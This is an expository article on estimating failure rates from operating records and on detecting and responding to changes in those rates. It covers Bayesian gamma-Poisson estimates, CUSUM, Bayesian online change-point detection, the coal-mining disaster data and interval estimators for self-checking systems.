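# Detecting changes in failure rates and resetting safety estimates

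## Failure rates, Bayesian estimates and the effect of a sudden change

Failure-rate estimation is the part of reliability engineering that uses a system's operating record to infer how often the system will fail. Engineers make such estimates for nuclear plant equipment, underwater robots and driverless cars, and drug-safety specialists use closely related methods for side effects. The usual methods pool the whole record and assume that the rate has stayed constant. If the rate changes, for example because a sensor wears out or a developer ships new software, the older data no longer reflect current conditions, and an estimate that includes them can stay wrong for a long time. The remedies come from statistics, chiefly change detection (the search for when a random process changed) and Bayesian inference.

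The event rate, λ, is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation during which an event could have occurred, and its unit depends on the kind of failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses three units in one worked example about losses of off-site power: 1 loss of power in 9.2 operating years, 1 failure of backup equipment to start in 75 demands, and no failures to keep running in 146 running hours. Time when the event could not have happened does not count. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) models an underwater vehicle that inspects and cleans the chains of floating wind turbines. In the model, the vehicle can cause catastrophic damage only while cleaning, so an hour of travel between chains provides no evidence about the damage rate.

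Getting from a count of events to a rate takes a model of how events arrive. The standard one is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. The probability of exactly n events in an exposure t is then

Pr(n events in t) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

and the expected number is λt. At a rate of 1 failure per 1,000 hours, a given stretch of 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of passing without a failure, a 37% chance of exactly one, and an 8% chance of three or more. Chance alone therefore produces both quiet spells and clusters. Either assumption of the model can fail. A single defect may set off a burst of failures, which breaks independence, and a worn part or a new version breaks the constancy of the rate.

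### The gamma prior and the posterior mean

A Bayesian estimate begins with a prior, the probability distribution that the assessor gives the rate before taking the data into account, and ends with a posterior, the distribution afterwards. For event rates the common prior is a gamma distribution with parameters α (the shape) and β. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ), and its mean is α/β. Seen as a function of λ, the Poisson probability above is proportional to λⁿ e^(−λt). The product of the two is proportional to λ^(α+n−1) e^(−(β+t)λ), which is again a gamma distribution, with α+n in place of α and β+t in place of β. The posterior mean follows at once:

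(α + n)/(β + t) = [β/(β + t)] × (α/β) + [t/(β + t)] × (n/t)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the prior mean α/β and the observed frequency n/t. The prior has the same effect as having already watched the system for β hours and counted α failures. Once t is much larger than β, the estimate is close to n/t.

In the NRC example, industry-wide experience gave a prior mean of 0.036 losses of off-site power a year. One loss in 9.2 years, an observed frequency of 0.109 a year, raised the mean to 0.049. These figures imply that the prior carried as much weight as roughly 40 years of operation. For failures to run, the prior had α = 1.32 and β = 1,137 hours, which gives a mean of 1.16 failures per 1,000 hours. The 146 hours without a failure lowered that mean only to 1.03.

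A heavy prior keeps the estimate stable while data are scarce, but someone has to justify its weight. Zhao and colleagues say that choosing suitable values for the prior is very challenging because experts may each propose different ones. They replace the single values with ranges, which yield an interval of estimates. The formula treats β hours of prior belief exactly like β hours of old operating data, and both hold the estimate near its earlier value.

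### Records without a failure

For many serious failures, n is zero, so n/t is also zero, which is not a sensible estimate of the rate. An upper bound is more useful. Take a gamma prior with shape 1 and a negligible β. With no events, the likelihood is e^(−λt), the posterior density is t e^(−λt), and the posterior probability that the rate exceeds u is e^(−ut). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives u = ln(20)/t = 2.996/t, or about 3/t. After 10,000 failure-free hours, an assessor with this prior can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per 10,000 hours. To claim a rate below one failure per million hours with the same confidence, the assessor needs about 3 million failure-free hours.

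Non-Bayesian statistics gives the same number, where 3/t is the rate at which a record of length t would have only a 5% chance of staying free of events. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use the number of patients in place of hours. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Regulatory guidance also uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale, which, according to the review, can make an effect look more common than it is. This is expected when an upper bound is used as an estimate, since the posterior mean under the prior above is 1/t, a third of the bound.

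How informative a record with no failures is depends on how it was collected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, of any report of zero events, how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The second question is about exposure. The first also applies to machines, because an unlogged failure lowers n, and better logging can raise the recorded failure rate while the true rate stays the same.

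The bound also depends on the prior, dropping from 3/t to about 1.9/t on the same data if the shape is 0.5 instead of 1. Because of this sensitivity, some methods for unseen failures require only a few bounds on the rate from the assessor instead of a full prior. The 3/t bound holds only if the rate was constant over the whole of t. If the rate may have changed after hour 9,000 of a failure-free 10,000-hour record, only the last 1,000 hours bear directly on the present rate. On their own, they support a bound of 3 per 1,000 hours, ten times the bound from the full record.

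### How the estimate lags behind a change

Suppose a system runs for 10,000 hours at a true rate of 1 failure per 1,000 hours, and the rate then jumps to 5 per 1,000 hours. The moment of the jump is the change point. Assume that the prior is negligible, so the estimate is n/t, and that failures arrive in exactly their expected numbers. The system has had 10 failures by the change point. After 1,000 more hours it has had 15 failures in 11,000 hours, so the estimate is 1.36 per 1,000 hours, just over a quarter of the new true rate.

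| Hours since the change | Failures on record | Hours on record | Estimate per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 11,000 | 1.36 |
| 5,000 | 35 | 15,000 | 2.33 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 20,000 | 3.00 |
| 30,000 | 160 | 40,000 | 4.00 |
| 70,000 | 360 | 80,000 | 4.50 |

If the old record has length T and the system has since run for a further exposure s, the estimate falls short of the new rate by the size of the jump times T/(T + s). It gets halfway to the new rate only when s equals T, by which time 50 failures have occurred at the higher rate. A longer clean record counts in a system's favour, but it also makes the estimate slower to reflect a decline. Had the system run for 100,000 hours before the jump, the estimate 1,000 hours afterwards would be 1.04.

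The posterior's uncertainty bounds do not show that its estimate is too low. With 15 failures in 11,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 2.0 per 1,000 hours, and with 60 failures in 20,000 hours it is 3.7. Both bounds are below the true rate of 5. The first 1,000 hours after the change, taken alone, would give a mean of 5 and a 90% interval from about 2.0 to 9.2, which is wide but contains the true rate.

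The problem is the assumption of a constant rate, not Bayes' theorem. Under that assumption, the only data that affect the posterior are the number of failures, n, and the total operating time, t, so the order of the failures makes no difference. Ten failures in 10,000 hours followed by five in the next 1,000 hours give the same posterior as fifteen spread evenly over 11,000 hours.

*Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same lag in simulations that tracked the probability of an event per observation instead of a rate per hour. In one run, the probability rose from 0.3 to 0.7 after 500 observations, and a Bayesian interval estimator without change detection needed many more observations before its interval contained the new value. In another, the rise came after only 100 observations, and the interval still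 did not contain 0.7 when the run ended. The researchers chose these large rises, so the runs illustrate the lag but do not show how often it occurs in practice.

### Kinds of change

The worked example uses a step change, in which the rate jumps to a new value and stays there. Zhao and colleagues also simulated ramps, where the value climbs over a stretch of observations, and temporary changes, where it jumps and later returns. These distort a whole-record average differently. If the rate in the example climbed evenly from 1 to 5 over 10,000 hours, the estimate at the end of the ramp would be 2.0, compared with 3.0 if the rate had jumped to 5 at the start of those hours. A ramp also has no single point at which to cut the record. If the rate instead jumped to 5 for 1,000 hours and then returned to 1, the estimate would peak at 1.36, far below the actual rate of 5. After another 10,000 hours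 at the old rate, it would still be 1.19, somewhat above the actual rate of 1.

Changes also differ in whether their date is known. A software release has a known date, so the operator can divide the record there before the new version has failed. The date does not show whether the release changed the failure rate, or in which direction, so the operator must still judge how much of the old record applies. Repairs raise the same question. The robots that Zhao and colleagues studied in 2023 are modified after every major failure to remove or mitigate its cause, so each major failure ends one period of evidence and begins another.

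Other changes happen unannounced. Zhao and colleagues list a faulty disk drive or robot sensor, a cyberattack, a cloud service that stops meeting its contract, and a sudden increase in requests to a web server. The cloud provider may know exactly when its service changed while its customers do not. Defects in software under development fall between the two cases, because the developers know the date of every code change but must still work out which one introduced the defect.

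The direction of a change matters because missing a rise in the failure rate is more dangerous than missing a fall. A missed rise makes the system look safer than it is, and people keep relying on it. If the operator in the worked example must stop the system when its estimated rate passes 2 per 1,000 hours, the estimate takes about 3,300 hours to reach that limit after the rise from 1 to 5. The system fails about 17 times in that period, compared with about 7 times for a system just at the limit. If a repair instead lowers the rate from 5 to 1 after 10,000 hours, the estimate is still 4.64 after another 1,000 hours, and the operator may keep restrictions that the system no longer needs. This costs money and wastes the evidence gathered since the repair, but the real risk is lower than the estimate.

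For events that the operator wants, a missed fall in the rate hides the danger, rather than a missed rise. In another simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a sensor on an underwater vehicle drops from 6 measurements a second to 2 after 300 seconds, and the vehicle no longer meets its requirement of at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres surveyed. A minute after the drop, the average over the whole run would still be 5.3 a second.

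There are three main ways to deal with the lag. An operator can try to detect the change and then reset the estimator, discarding or replacing what it derived from data before the estimated change point. Zhao and colleagues suggest this for their interval estimator when the true rate is not constant. Alternatively, the estimator can always give older data less weight, so that the influence of the old record fades even if nobody notices a change. Finally, the assessor can keep the old evidence and guard against overconfidence by taking the worst posterior result over all priors consistent with a few stated beliefs about the system and the change.

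## Detecting a change in an event rate

The order of the failures contains evidence that a whole-record estimate does not use. The system in the earlier example fails 10 times in 10,000 hours and then 5 times in the next 1,000. At the old rate of 1 per 1,000 hours, a given stretch of 1,000 hours has only a 0.4% chance of five or more failures, so the cluster is strong evidence of a rise. An operator who acts on it can stop relying on the old record long before the whole-record estimate reflects the new rate.

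Chance also produces clusters of failures, and a longer record is likely to contain more of them. If 100,000 hours at an unchanged rate are divided into 100 separate stretches of 1,000 hours, the chance that at least one stretch contains five or more failures is 31%. Every detection method therefore trades false alarms (reports of a change when the rate has not changed) against detection delay (the exposure between the change point and the alarm). Fromont, Grela and Le Guével (2021), in *Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes*, divide the methods into online and retrospective. Online methods process the data as they arrive and are designed to raise an alarm as close as possible to the change. Retrospective methods search a finished record for a change and estimate its date and size.

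### CUSUM for event times

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is among the most widely used online methods. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for continuous inspection in quality control. It compares two rates that the operator chooses beforehand, the old rate λ0 and a new rate λ1 that the operator wants to detect.

At a constant rate λ, the probability density of n events at particular times within an exposure t is λⁿ e^(−λt). Dividing the density for λ1 by the density for λ0 and taking the logarithm gives

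n ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)t

Each event therefore adds ln(λ1/λ0) to the evidence for the new rate, and each unit of exposure subtracts λ1 − λ0. Page's method keeps this sum at zero or above. Otherwise, a long period with few or no events would push it far below zero, and after a change it would have to climb back to zero before it could start approaching the alarm threshold. The method raises an alarm when the sum reaches that threshold.

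Suppose that λ0 is 1 and λ1 is 3 failures per 1,000 hours, and that the threshold is 4. The sum starts at zero. Each failure adds ln 3 = 1.10 to it, and every 100 hours subtracts 0.2. Failures arrive after gaps of 300, 200, 400, 250, 150 and 100 hours.

| Failure | Gap in hours | Total hours | Sum just before | Sum just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 200 | 500 | 0.70 | 1.80 |
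| 3 | 400 | 900 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,150 | 1.60 | 2.69 |
| 5 | 150 | 1,300 | 2.39 | 3.49 |
| 6 | 100 | 1,400 | 3.29 | 4.39 |

The sixth failure takes the sum past 4, triggering the alarm after 1,400 hours. Baron and Malov (2021), in *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes*, show that the last time the sum was zero is the maximum-likelihood estimate of when the change began, meaning the start time that makes the data most probable. In the example, this is hour 300, just before the first failure.

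The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. With these two rates and a threshold of 4, the average time to a false alarm is about 81,000 hours. If the rate rises to 3 while the sum is at zero, the alarm takes about 2,600 hours on average, so the sequence in the table was quicker than most. Raising the threshold to 5 lengthens the average time to a false alarm to about 230,000 hours and the average delay to about 3,400. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially, so accepting a modest increase in delay makes false alarms much less frequent.

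The choice of λ1 also affects which changes the sum detects. At the old rate, the sum falls by an average of 0.90 per 1,000 hours, and at a rate of 3 it rises by an average of 1.30. The average drift is zero at a rate of 1.82. If the true rate rose only to 1.5, the sum would still tend to fall, and only a chance cluster of events would set off the alarm. To detect a small rise, an operator must choose a smaller λ1 and accept that detection will be slower. To detect a fall in the rate, the operator sets λ1 below λ0, so that exposure adds to the sum and events subtract from it.

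Many systems have busy and quiet periods, so their normal rate varies. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) treats this case with call-centre data. It assumes that the normal rate follows a known pattern over time and that a change multiplies the whole pattern by a known factor ρ. Each event then adds ln ρ to the log-likelihood ratio, and the passage of time subtracts from it at ρ − 1 times the current normal rate. Ten calls in a busy hour are therefore weaker evidence of an increase than ten calls in an hour at night.

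### What the optimality theorems cover

Page's rule is the best possible under a criterion that Gary Lorden proposed in 1971, as Figueroa-López and Ólafsson (2016) recount in *Change-point detection for Lévy processes*. The criterion ranks detection rules by their worst average delay. For each possible change point, and each possible history up to it, one computes the average delay from the change to the alarm, then takes the largest of these averages. The best rule makes this worst average delay as small as possible among all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least some chosen length. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) explains that the criterion gives a delay guaranteed regardless of how the data behaved before the change.

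Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this standard, meaning that its worst average delay approaches the best possible as the required time between false alarms tends to infinity. Fifteen years later, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any finite required time. Both results concern independent observations taken one at a time. Later work extended optimality to a proportional change in the rate of a Poisson process, and Figueroa-López and Ólafsson extended it to Lévy processes, a broad family of random processes with jumps that includes the Poisson process.

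CUSUM's average delay is longest when the sum is at zero at the time of the change, and the delays of 2,600 and 3,400 hours above are for this case. No other rule with the same average time to a false alarm can guarantee a shorter average delay for the same old and new rates. This guarantee assumes that both rates are known exactly and that events are independent. If the true old rate is 1.3 instead of 1, the guarantee no longer holds, and false alarms come sooner than the design allows.

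### The disorder problem

Andrey Kolmogorov and Albert Shiryaev instead gave the time of the change a prior distribution, in a formulation called the disorder problem. For continuous time the usual choice is an exponential distribution, which gives the change the same chance of arriving in each unit of exposure, however long the system has run. The aim is to minimise the expected delay in detecting the change while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a limit.

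For a Poisson process, the posterior is easy to follow through the odds φ, the probability that the rate has already changed divided by the probability that it has not. At each event the odds jump to φ × λ1/λ0. Between events they change at the rate

p(1 + φ) − (λ1 − λ0)φ

The first term is the constant chance that a change has just occurred, and the second is the evidence from time without an event. The operator raises the alarm when the probability of a change exceeds a set threshold.

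The probability that the rate has risen depends heavily on p, as the six failures in the table show. If the operator expects a change about once in 10,000 hours, the probability is 62% after the fifth failure and 81% after the sixth. If the operator expects a change only once in 100,000 hours, it is 27% after the sixth. The same data therefore justify an alarm for the first operator but only continued watching for the second. CUSUM does not use p, but raising its threshold has a similar effect to lowering p, because more evidence is then needed before an alarm.

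Mathematicians have since solved several versions of the problem for Poisson processes, and *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) lists some of them. In one, called "adaptive", the operator knows the old rate but not the new one. This is closer to practice, where an operator usually has a long record at the old rate and no data on what the system will do after a fault.

### Dating a change in hindsight: British coal-mining disasters

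A retrospective analysis can estimate the rates before and after the change from the whole record, so it doesn't require either rate in advance. The standard example is a list of 191 coal-mining explosions in Britain that killed ten or more men between March 1851 and March 1962. The explosions were frequent in the early decades and much rarer later. R. G. Jarrett published the corrected list in 1979, and statisticians have used it ever since to test methods for finding a change.

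*Interfailure Data with Constant Hazard Function in the Presence of Change-Points* (Achcar, Loibel and Andrade) credits Adrian Raftery and V. E. Akman with the first Bayesian analysis of a Poisson process with one change point. In their model, the rate before the change, the rate after it and the date of the change are all unknown. Akman and Raftery's companion paper, *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process* (1986), derived non-Bayesian estimates and intervals for the same three quantities.

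A version with yearly counts shows how the calculation works. Give each of the two rates a gamma prior with α = 1 and β = 1 year, and treat every year as equally likely to be the last at the old rate. Suppose that this year is year m of the 112, and that S of the 191 disasters happened up to then. For any given pair of rates, the probability of the counts is a product of Poisson probabilities. Averaging over the two priors removes the unknown rates and leaves a weight for each m:

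[S! / (1 + m)^(S+1)] × [(191 − S)! / (113 − m)^(192−S)]

The first bracket is the score for the years up to m, assuming one rate throughout, and the second is the same score for the years after m. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the posterior distribution of the date.

| Last year at the old rate | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| 1885 or earlier | 1% |
| 1886 | 8% |
| 1887 | 9% |
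| 1888 | 3% |
| 1889 | 14% |
| 1890 | 18% |
| 1891 | 25% |
| 1892 | 10% |
| 1893 to 1896 | 10% |
| 1897 or later | 1% |

The most probable last year at the old rate is 1891. Through 1891 there were 127 disasters in 41 years, or 3.1 a year, and afterwards there were 64 in 71 years, or 0.9 a year. The evidence that the rate changed is overwhelming, because the counts are about 4 trillion times as probable under this model as under a constant rate with the same prior. The date of the change is much less certain. Even with 191 events and a rate that fell by more than two-thirds, the interval that covers 98% of the probability is 11 years long, from 1886 to 1896.

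Historians of the data usually attribute the drop in the rate to the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887. According to Lancaster University's *Yearly Coal Mining Disasters* (2022), the Act took effect on 1 January 1888. Before then, mines did not need ventilation and could store explosives underground. The Act also raised the minimum working age from 10 to 12. If the rate had dropped on the day the Act took effect, 1887 would have been the last year at the old rate, which has a posterior probability of 9%. A delayed effect would fit the later dates better, but a gradual one would contradict the model, which allows only a sudden jump. The analysis does not establish what caused the drop.

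If an inspector working at the time had run a CUSUM on the yearly counts, tuned to a fall from 3.1 to 0.9 a year with a threshold of 4, the alarm would have come at the end of 1897. That is six years after the most probable date of the change, with no earlier false alarm. The sum was last zero at the end of 1891, which agrees with the retrospective estimate. This test favors the CUSUM, because nobody in 1890 could have known that the new rate would be 0.9.

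The calculation also assumes exactly one change. With several changes, there are soon too many possible sets of dates to list. Fearnhead, in *Exact and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Multiple Changepoint problems*, avoids listing them by working backwards from the end of the record. For each time t, he computes the probability of all the data from t onwards, given that a new segment starts there. The next change may come at any later time s, so this probability is a sum over s of the product of three factors: the prior chance of a segment of that length, the probability of the data within the segment, and the already computed probability of everything after s. Another term covers the case of no further change. A computer can then use these values to draw complete sets of change points directly from the posterior.

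Before this method, researchers mostly used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the possible sets of dates by a random walk. The walk has to run long enough to be representative. Fearnhead notes that the walk in Peter Green's 1995 analysis of the coal data was too short, and that a later run 25 times as long did cover the posterior.

The prior for how often changes happen still affects the estimated number of changes. Fearnhead tested his method on about 4,000 measurements of underground rock from a borehole. The posterior mean was 43 changes with a prior probability of 0.004 of a change at each measurement, and 52 with a probability of 0.013, the value that fitted the data best. The estimated signal looked similar in both cases, which suggests that the estimate of the current level is less sensitive to the prior than the count of changes is.

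### Bayesian online change-point detection

The online version of this analysis estimates only when the most recent change occurred. *Online Inference for Multiple Changepoint Problems* (Fearnhead and Liu, 2007) gave an exact algorithm and a faster approximation. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gave the formulation that most later work uses. This formulation keeps a probability for every possible run length r (the time since the last change point) and updates all of these probabilities with each new observation.

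The user has to supply a hazard function, H, which gives the chance that a run ends at its present length, given that it has lasted that long. If the time between changes follows a geometric distribution with a mean of g steps, the hazard is constant at 1/g. For a system that wears out, the hazard should increase with the run length. *BLAST* (2025), which adapts the method to images, still recommends using any knowledge of how changes arise to choose the hazard, and a constant one otherwise.

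For failure counts the method combines easily with a gamma prior. Each possible run has its own α and β, computed only from the data since that run began. When a new count x arrives, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. For each run, compute the probability of the new count. Averaging the Poisson probability over the run's gamma distribution gives [Γ(α + x) / (Γ(α) x!)] × [β/(β + 1)]^α × [1/(β + 1)]^x, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.
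2. Multiply the run's previous probability by this number and by 1 − H. The result is the weight of the case in which the run continues and grows by one step.
3. Multiply by H instead, and add up the results for all runs. This is the weight of a new change, which sets the run length to zero.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
5. Add x to α and 1 to β for every continuing run, and give the new run the original prior.

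Suppose a system has 1, 0, 1, 5 and 5 failures in five successive months. The prior has α = 1 and β = 1 month, and the hazard is a constant 0.1, so the user expects a change about every ten months.

| Month | Failures | Probability of no change so far | Estimate per month | Estimate assuming a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 74% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
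| 4 | 5 | 44% | 2.03 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 2.93 | 2.17 |

After the fifth month the most probable run length is two months, at 47%, which puts the change just before the first bad month. The estimated rate is the average of the estimates for each run length, weighted by probability. It moves towards the new rate faster than the constant-rate estimate does, and the user doesn't have to decide when to discard the old data. It stays below 5 because the algorithm still gives some probability to the longer runs and the prior pulls the estimate for each short run towards 1.

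The prior also affects how quickly the method detects a change. Each new run starts from the prior, so the prior determines how well a recent change can explain the latest data. A user who wants to be neutral might choose a nearly flat prior, such as α = 1 and β = 0.0001. This prior spreads its probability over enormous rates, so the first count in a new run has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whatever its value. That low probability counts against every proposed change and slows detection. A prior that covers the rates that could plausibly follow a change works better than a nearly flat one.

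Adams and MacKay also ran their algorithm on the coal-mining disasters, week by week, with a gamma prior of α = 1 and β = 1 week and an average of 1,000 weeks between changes. They plotted the run-length distribution beside the date of the 1887 Act but gave no estimate of the change point. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) examined the yearly counts and found the most probable run length "very unstable" from one year to the next. Its remedy is to wait for data from later years and use them to revise the run length for a given year. The sporadic jumps disappeared with a lag of 15 years, and the estimate settled on year 41 (1891) with lags of 25 and 30 years.

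That result limits how useful the most probable run length can be as an alarm signal. When disasters happen about once a year, a few unlucky years look much like a new change in the rate, and only more data can distinguish the two. The weighted estimate of the rate is less affected than a single chosen date, but the 2017 paper found that it was also unstable.

Computing time is seldom a problem. The number of possible run lengths grows with the record, so each new observation takes more work than the last, and the total work is quadratic in the number of observations. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose combined probability is below a small limit such as 0.0001. Fearnhead and Liu make the total work linear with a resampling method that introduces small errors.

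### The restarted version and its guarantees

The run-length distribution does not include a rule for when to declare a change. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (Alami, Maillard and Féraud, 2020) notes that the original algorithm "performs no detection at all" and that nobody had worked out its false-alarm rate or detection delay. Alami, Maillard and Féraud modified the algorithm so that they could prove bounds on both.

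Their version handles yes-or-no data, such as whether a system fails on each demand. It compares two explanations of the record since the last restart. The first is that the failure probability stayed constant, and the second is that it changed at some point s. For a stretch of n demands with k failures, averaging over all failure probabilities with equal weight gives the exact sequence of outcomes a probability of 1/[(n + 1) × C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k demands out of n. The record's probability under the second explanation is the product of two such terms, one for each side of s, multiplied by a small weight η that penalises the extra change. If this exceeds the record's probability under the first explanation for any s, the algorithm declares a change and restarts.

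Suppose a system fails once in 100 demands and then five times in the next 20. This record is 134 times as probable if the failure rate changed after demand 100 as it is if the rate stayed constant. In their experiments, Alami and colleagues set η to 1 divided by the number of demands since the last restart, which here is 1/120. Multiplying 134 by η gives more than 1, so the algorithm restarts at demand 120 if it has not already restarted.

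Alami and colleagues prove that if η is small enough, the probability of any false alarm between a restart and the next true change is at most a chosen δ. They also prove that if η is large enough, the algorithm detects the change, with probability at least 1 − δ, within a delay given by a formula. The delay is shorter when the change is larger and when the record before it is longer, because a longer record gives a more precise estimate of the old rate. A longer record does, however, make the whole-record average slower to reflect the change.

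Both guarantees are weaker in practice than they sound. The false-alarm theorem requires a much smaller η than the experiments use. With the 120 demands above and a false-alarm probability of 5%, η must be below one in a million, so the split record would have to be more than a million times as probable as the unsplit one, rather than 120 times. The experiments therefore show good performance for a setting the theorem does not cover.

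The delay bound has a different weakness for rare failures, because it depends on the square of the difference between the two failure probabilities. If the probability rises from 1 in 1,000 demands to 3 in 1,000, and η is 1/10,000, the leading term of the bound is about 1.2 million demands. The theoretical minimum average delay for a false-alarm probability of 1% is only about 3,500. Alami and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of difference is looser than the one used in the minimum, and say that this slightly reduced the optimality of the result. The loss is slight for probabilities near one-half, but it is a factor of hundreds for rare failures. The algorithm may well react far sooner than the bound, but there is no proof that it must.

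In simulations the restarted version was slightly faster than the original, and it detected some small changes that a rival method missed. On a sequence with three successive changes, the two versions gave almost the same curves. The proofs do not extend automatically to Poisson counts, which the researchers say would need careful separate work. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) extends them to outcomes of more than two kinds, such as success, minor failure and major failure. An operator with several similar systems can also compare their alarms. In *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Cheng and Maghsudi, 2023), several learning agents each run the detector and restart by majority vote. The vote filters out alarms caused by one agent's bad luck,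 but it would also filter out a fault that affects only one system.

### What each method needs and returns

The methods differ most in how much the user must know before the change.

| Method | Needs in advance | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Old rate, new rate, threshold | An alarm and an estimated date |
| Disorder problem | Old rate, new rate, chance of a change per unit of exposure, alarm level | The probability that the rate has changed, and an alarm |
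| Retrospective posterior | A prior for the rates, a prior for the dates, a finished record | Distributions for the dates and the rates |
| Bayesian online detection | A prior for the rates, a hazard function | A distribution for the time since the last change, and a current estimate |
| Restarted version | The weight η | An alarm |

Not knowing the new rate or the date of a lasting change makes it only moderately harder to detect. Fromont and colleagues worked out how large a change in a Poisson rate must be before any retrospective test can find it reliably. If the user knows either the size of a lasting change or its date, the smallest detectable change shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, where L measures the amount of data. If the user knows neither, it is larger by a factor of √(ln ln L), which is only 1.6 when L is a million. For a temporary change whose start and length are both unknown,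 the factor is √(ln L), or 3.7 for the same L. These factors leave out constants, so they show how the difficulty grows with L but cannot replace a calculation for a particular system.

Few methods do better than CUSUM for a system with a long, steady record and a specific rise that the operator fears, and its settings are easy to explain to a regulator. Its weakness is that it relies on a fixed pair of rates. When the size of the change is unknown, Bayesian online detection is more suitable, and it also gives a usable estimate at every step. However, it requires a hazard function that the data can rarely confirm, since one or two changes in a system's history provide almost no evidence of how often changes happen.

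The methods also leave different amounts of data for the next estimate. CUSUM dates the change to the last time its statistic was zero, so the operator can keep all the data since then, which in the worked example is 1,100 hours and six failures. The restarted version begins again at the step after the alarm, discarding both the old record and the failures that revealed the change. Keeping those failures can make the rate look too high, because the alarm was triggered partly by how close together they were. Six failures in 1,100 hours would give an estimate of 5.5 per 1,000 hours, even if the true rate had risen only to 3. An estimator that restarts after an alarm therefore needs a rule for replacing the old record. For example, iCPD, the interval method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2020, uses new priors after it detects a change.

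## Resetting an interval estimator after a detected change

Zhao and colleagues designed iCPD for systems that check their own reliability while they run. Such a system counts events like failed requests or sensor readings, estimates how often they occur, and recalculates whether it still meets its requirements. If it doesn't, it reconfigures itself. In their 2020 paper, they argue that the estimates should be intervals, because a single number doesn't show how uncertain a rate is and can lead engineers to approve a design that falls short of its requirements. The intervals must also recover after a sudden change, or the system will keep using outdated rates to check whether it meets its requirements.

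Epifani, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2010), in *Change-point detection for black-box services*, had already looked for sudden changes in the parameters of a Markov chain, the kind of model these checks use. According to Zhao and colleagues, this was the only earlier project to do so, and it had three limitations. It covered only chains that move in discrete steps, so it could estimate a probability per request but not a rate per hour. It returned single values instead of intervals. It also reran its full Markov chain Monte Carlo analysis after every new observation, which takes too much computing for a system that has to react as it runs. Other methods for learning such parameters during operation had no explicit change points and recovered slowly from changes.

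### Checking requirements with an interval Markov model

A Markov model describes a system as a set of states and the moves between them. In a continuous-time Markov chain, each move has a rate, and what happens next depends only on the current state. If the rates of all the moves out of a state add up to q, the probability that the system leaves that state within a time t is 1 − e^(−qt), and the probability that its next move is a particular one with rate λ is λ/q. Each move therefore behaves like an event in a Poisson process while the system is in that state, so an engineer can estimate its rate from how many times the move occurs and the total time spent in the state.

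Probabilistic model checkers are programs that take such a model and compute properties of the whole system, such as the chance that a mission fails or the energy it will probably use. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes how engineers use them to work out how failures of single components affect the reliability of a complex system, and lists self-adaptive software as a popular application.

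In an interval Markov model, some of the rates or probabilities are ranges, and the checker returns a range for each property. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives a small example for PRISM, a widely used checker. A move to the next location succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and otherwise the position stays the same. PRISM finds the best and worst results possible for values within the ranges.

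A machine with two states, working and under repair, shows why the range matters. It fails at rate λ and returns to work at rate μ. In the long run, failures and repairs balance, so the share of time spent under repair is λ/(λ + μ). Suppose that a repair takes 10 hours on average, which makes μ 100 per 1,000 hours, and that the operator allows at most 1% downtime. If λ is exactly 1 failure per 1,000 hours, downtime is 0.99% and the machine meets the limit. If the operator knows only that λ is between 0.83 and 1.33, downtime could be from 0.8% to 1.3%, so the check cannot confirm that the machine meets the limit.

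### The IPSP bounds for a rate

The estimator that supplies these ranges is called IPSP, for imprecise probability with sets of priors. It starts from the posterior mean in the first section, a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency. Instead of a single prior, the assessor gives two ranges. The prior rate lies between L and U, and the weight of the prior, in hours of imagined operation, lies between v and V. Zhao and colleagues prove, in Theorem 2 of their 2023 paper, that after n events in an exposure t the posterior mean lies between these bounds:

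Lower bound = (VL + n)/(V + t) if n/t ≥ L, and (vL + n)/(v + t) otherwise

Upper bound = (VU + n)/(V + t) if n/t ≤ U, and (vU + n)/(v + t) otherwise

The lower bound always uses the lowest prior rate, L. If the observed frequency is above L, giving the prior more weight lowers the mean, so the minimum is at the largest weight. If the frequency is below L, giving the data more weight lowers the mean, so the minimum is at the smallest prior weight. The upper bound follows by the same reasoning in the other direction. For yes-or-no data, the formulas are the same, with a number of observations in place of hours.

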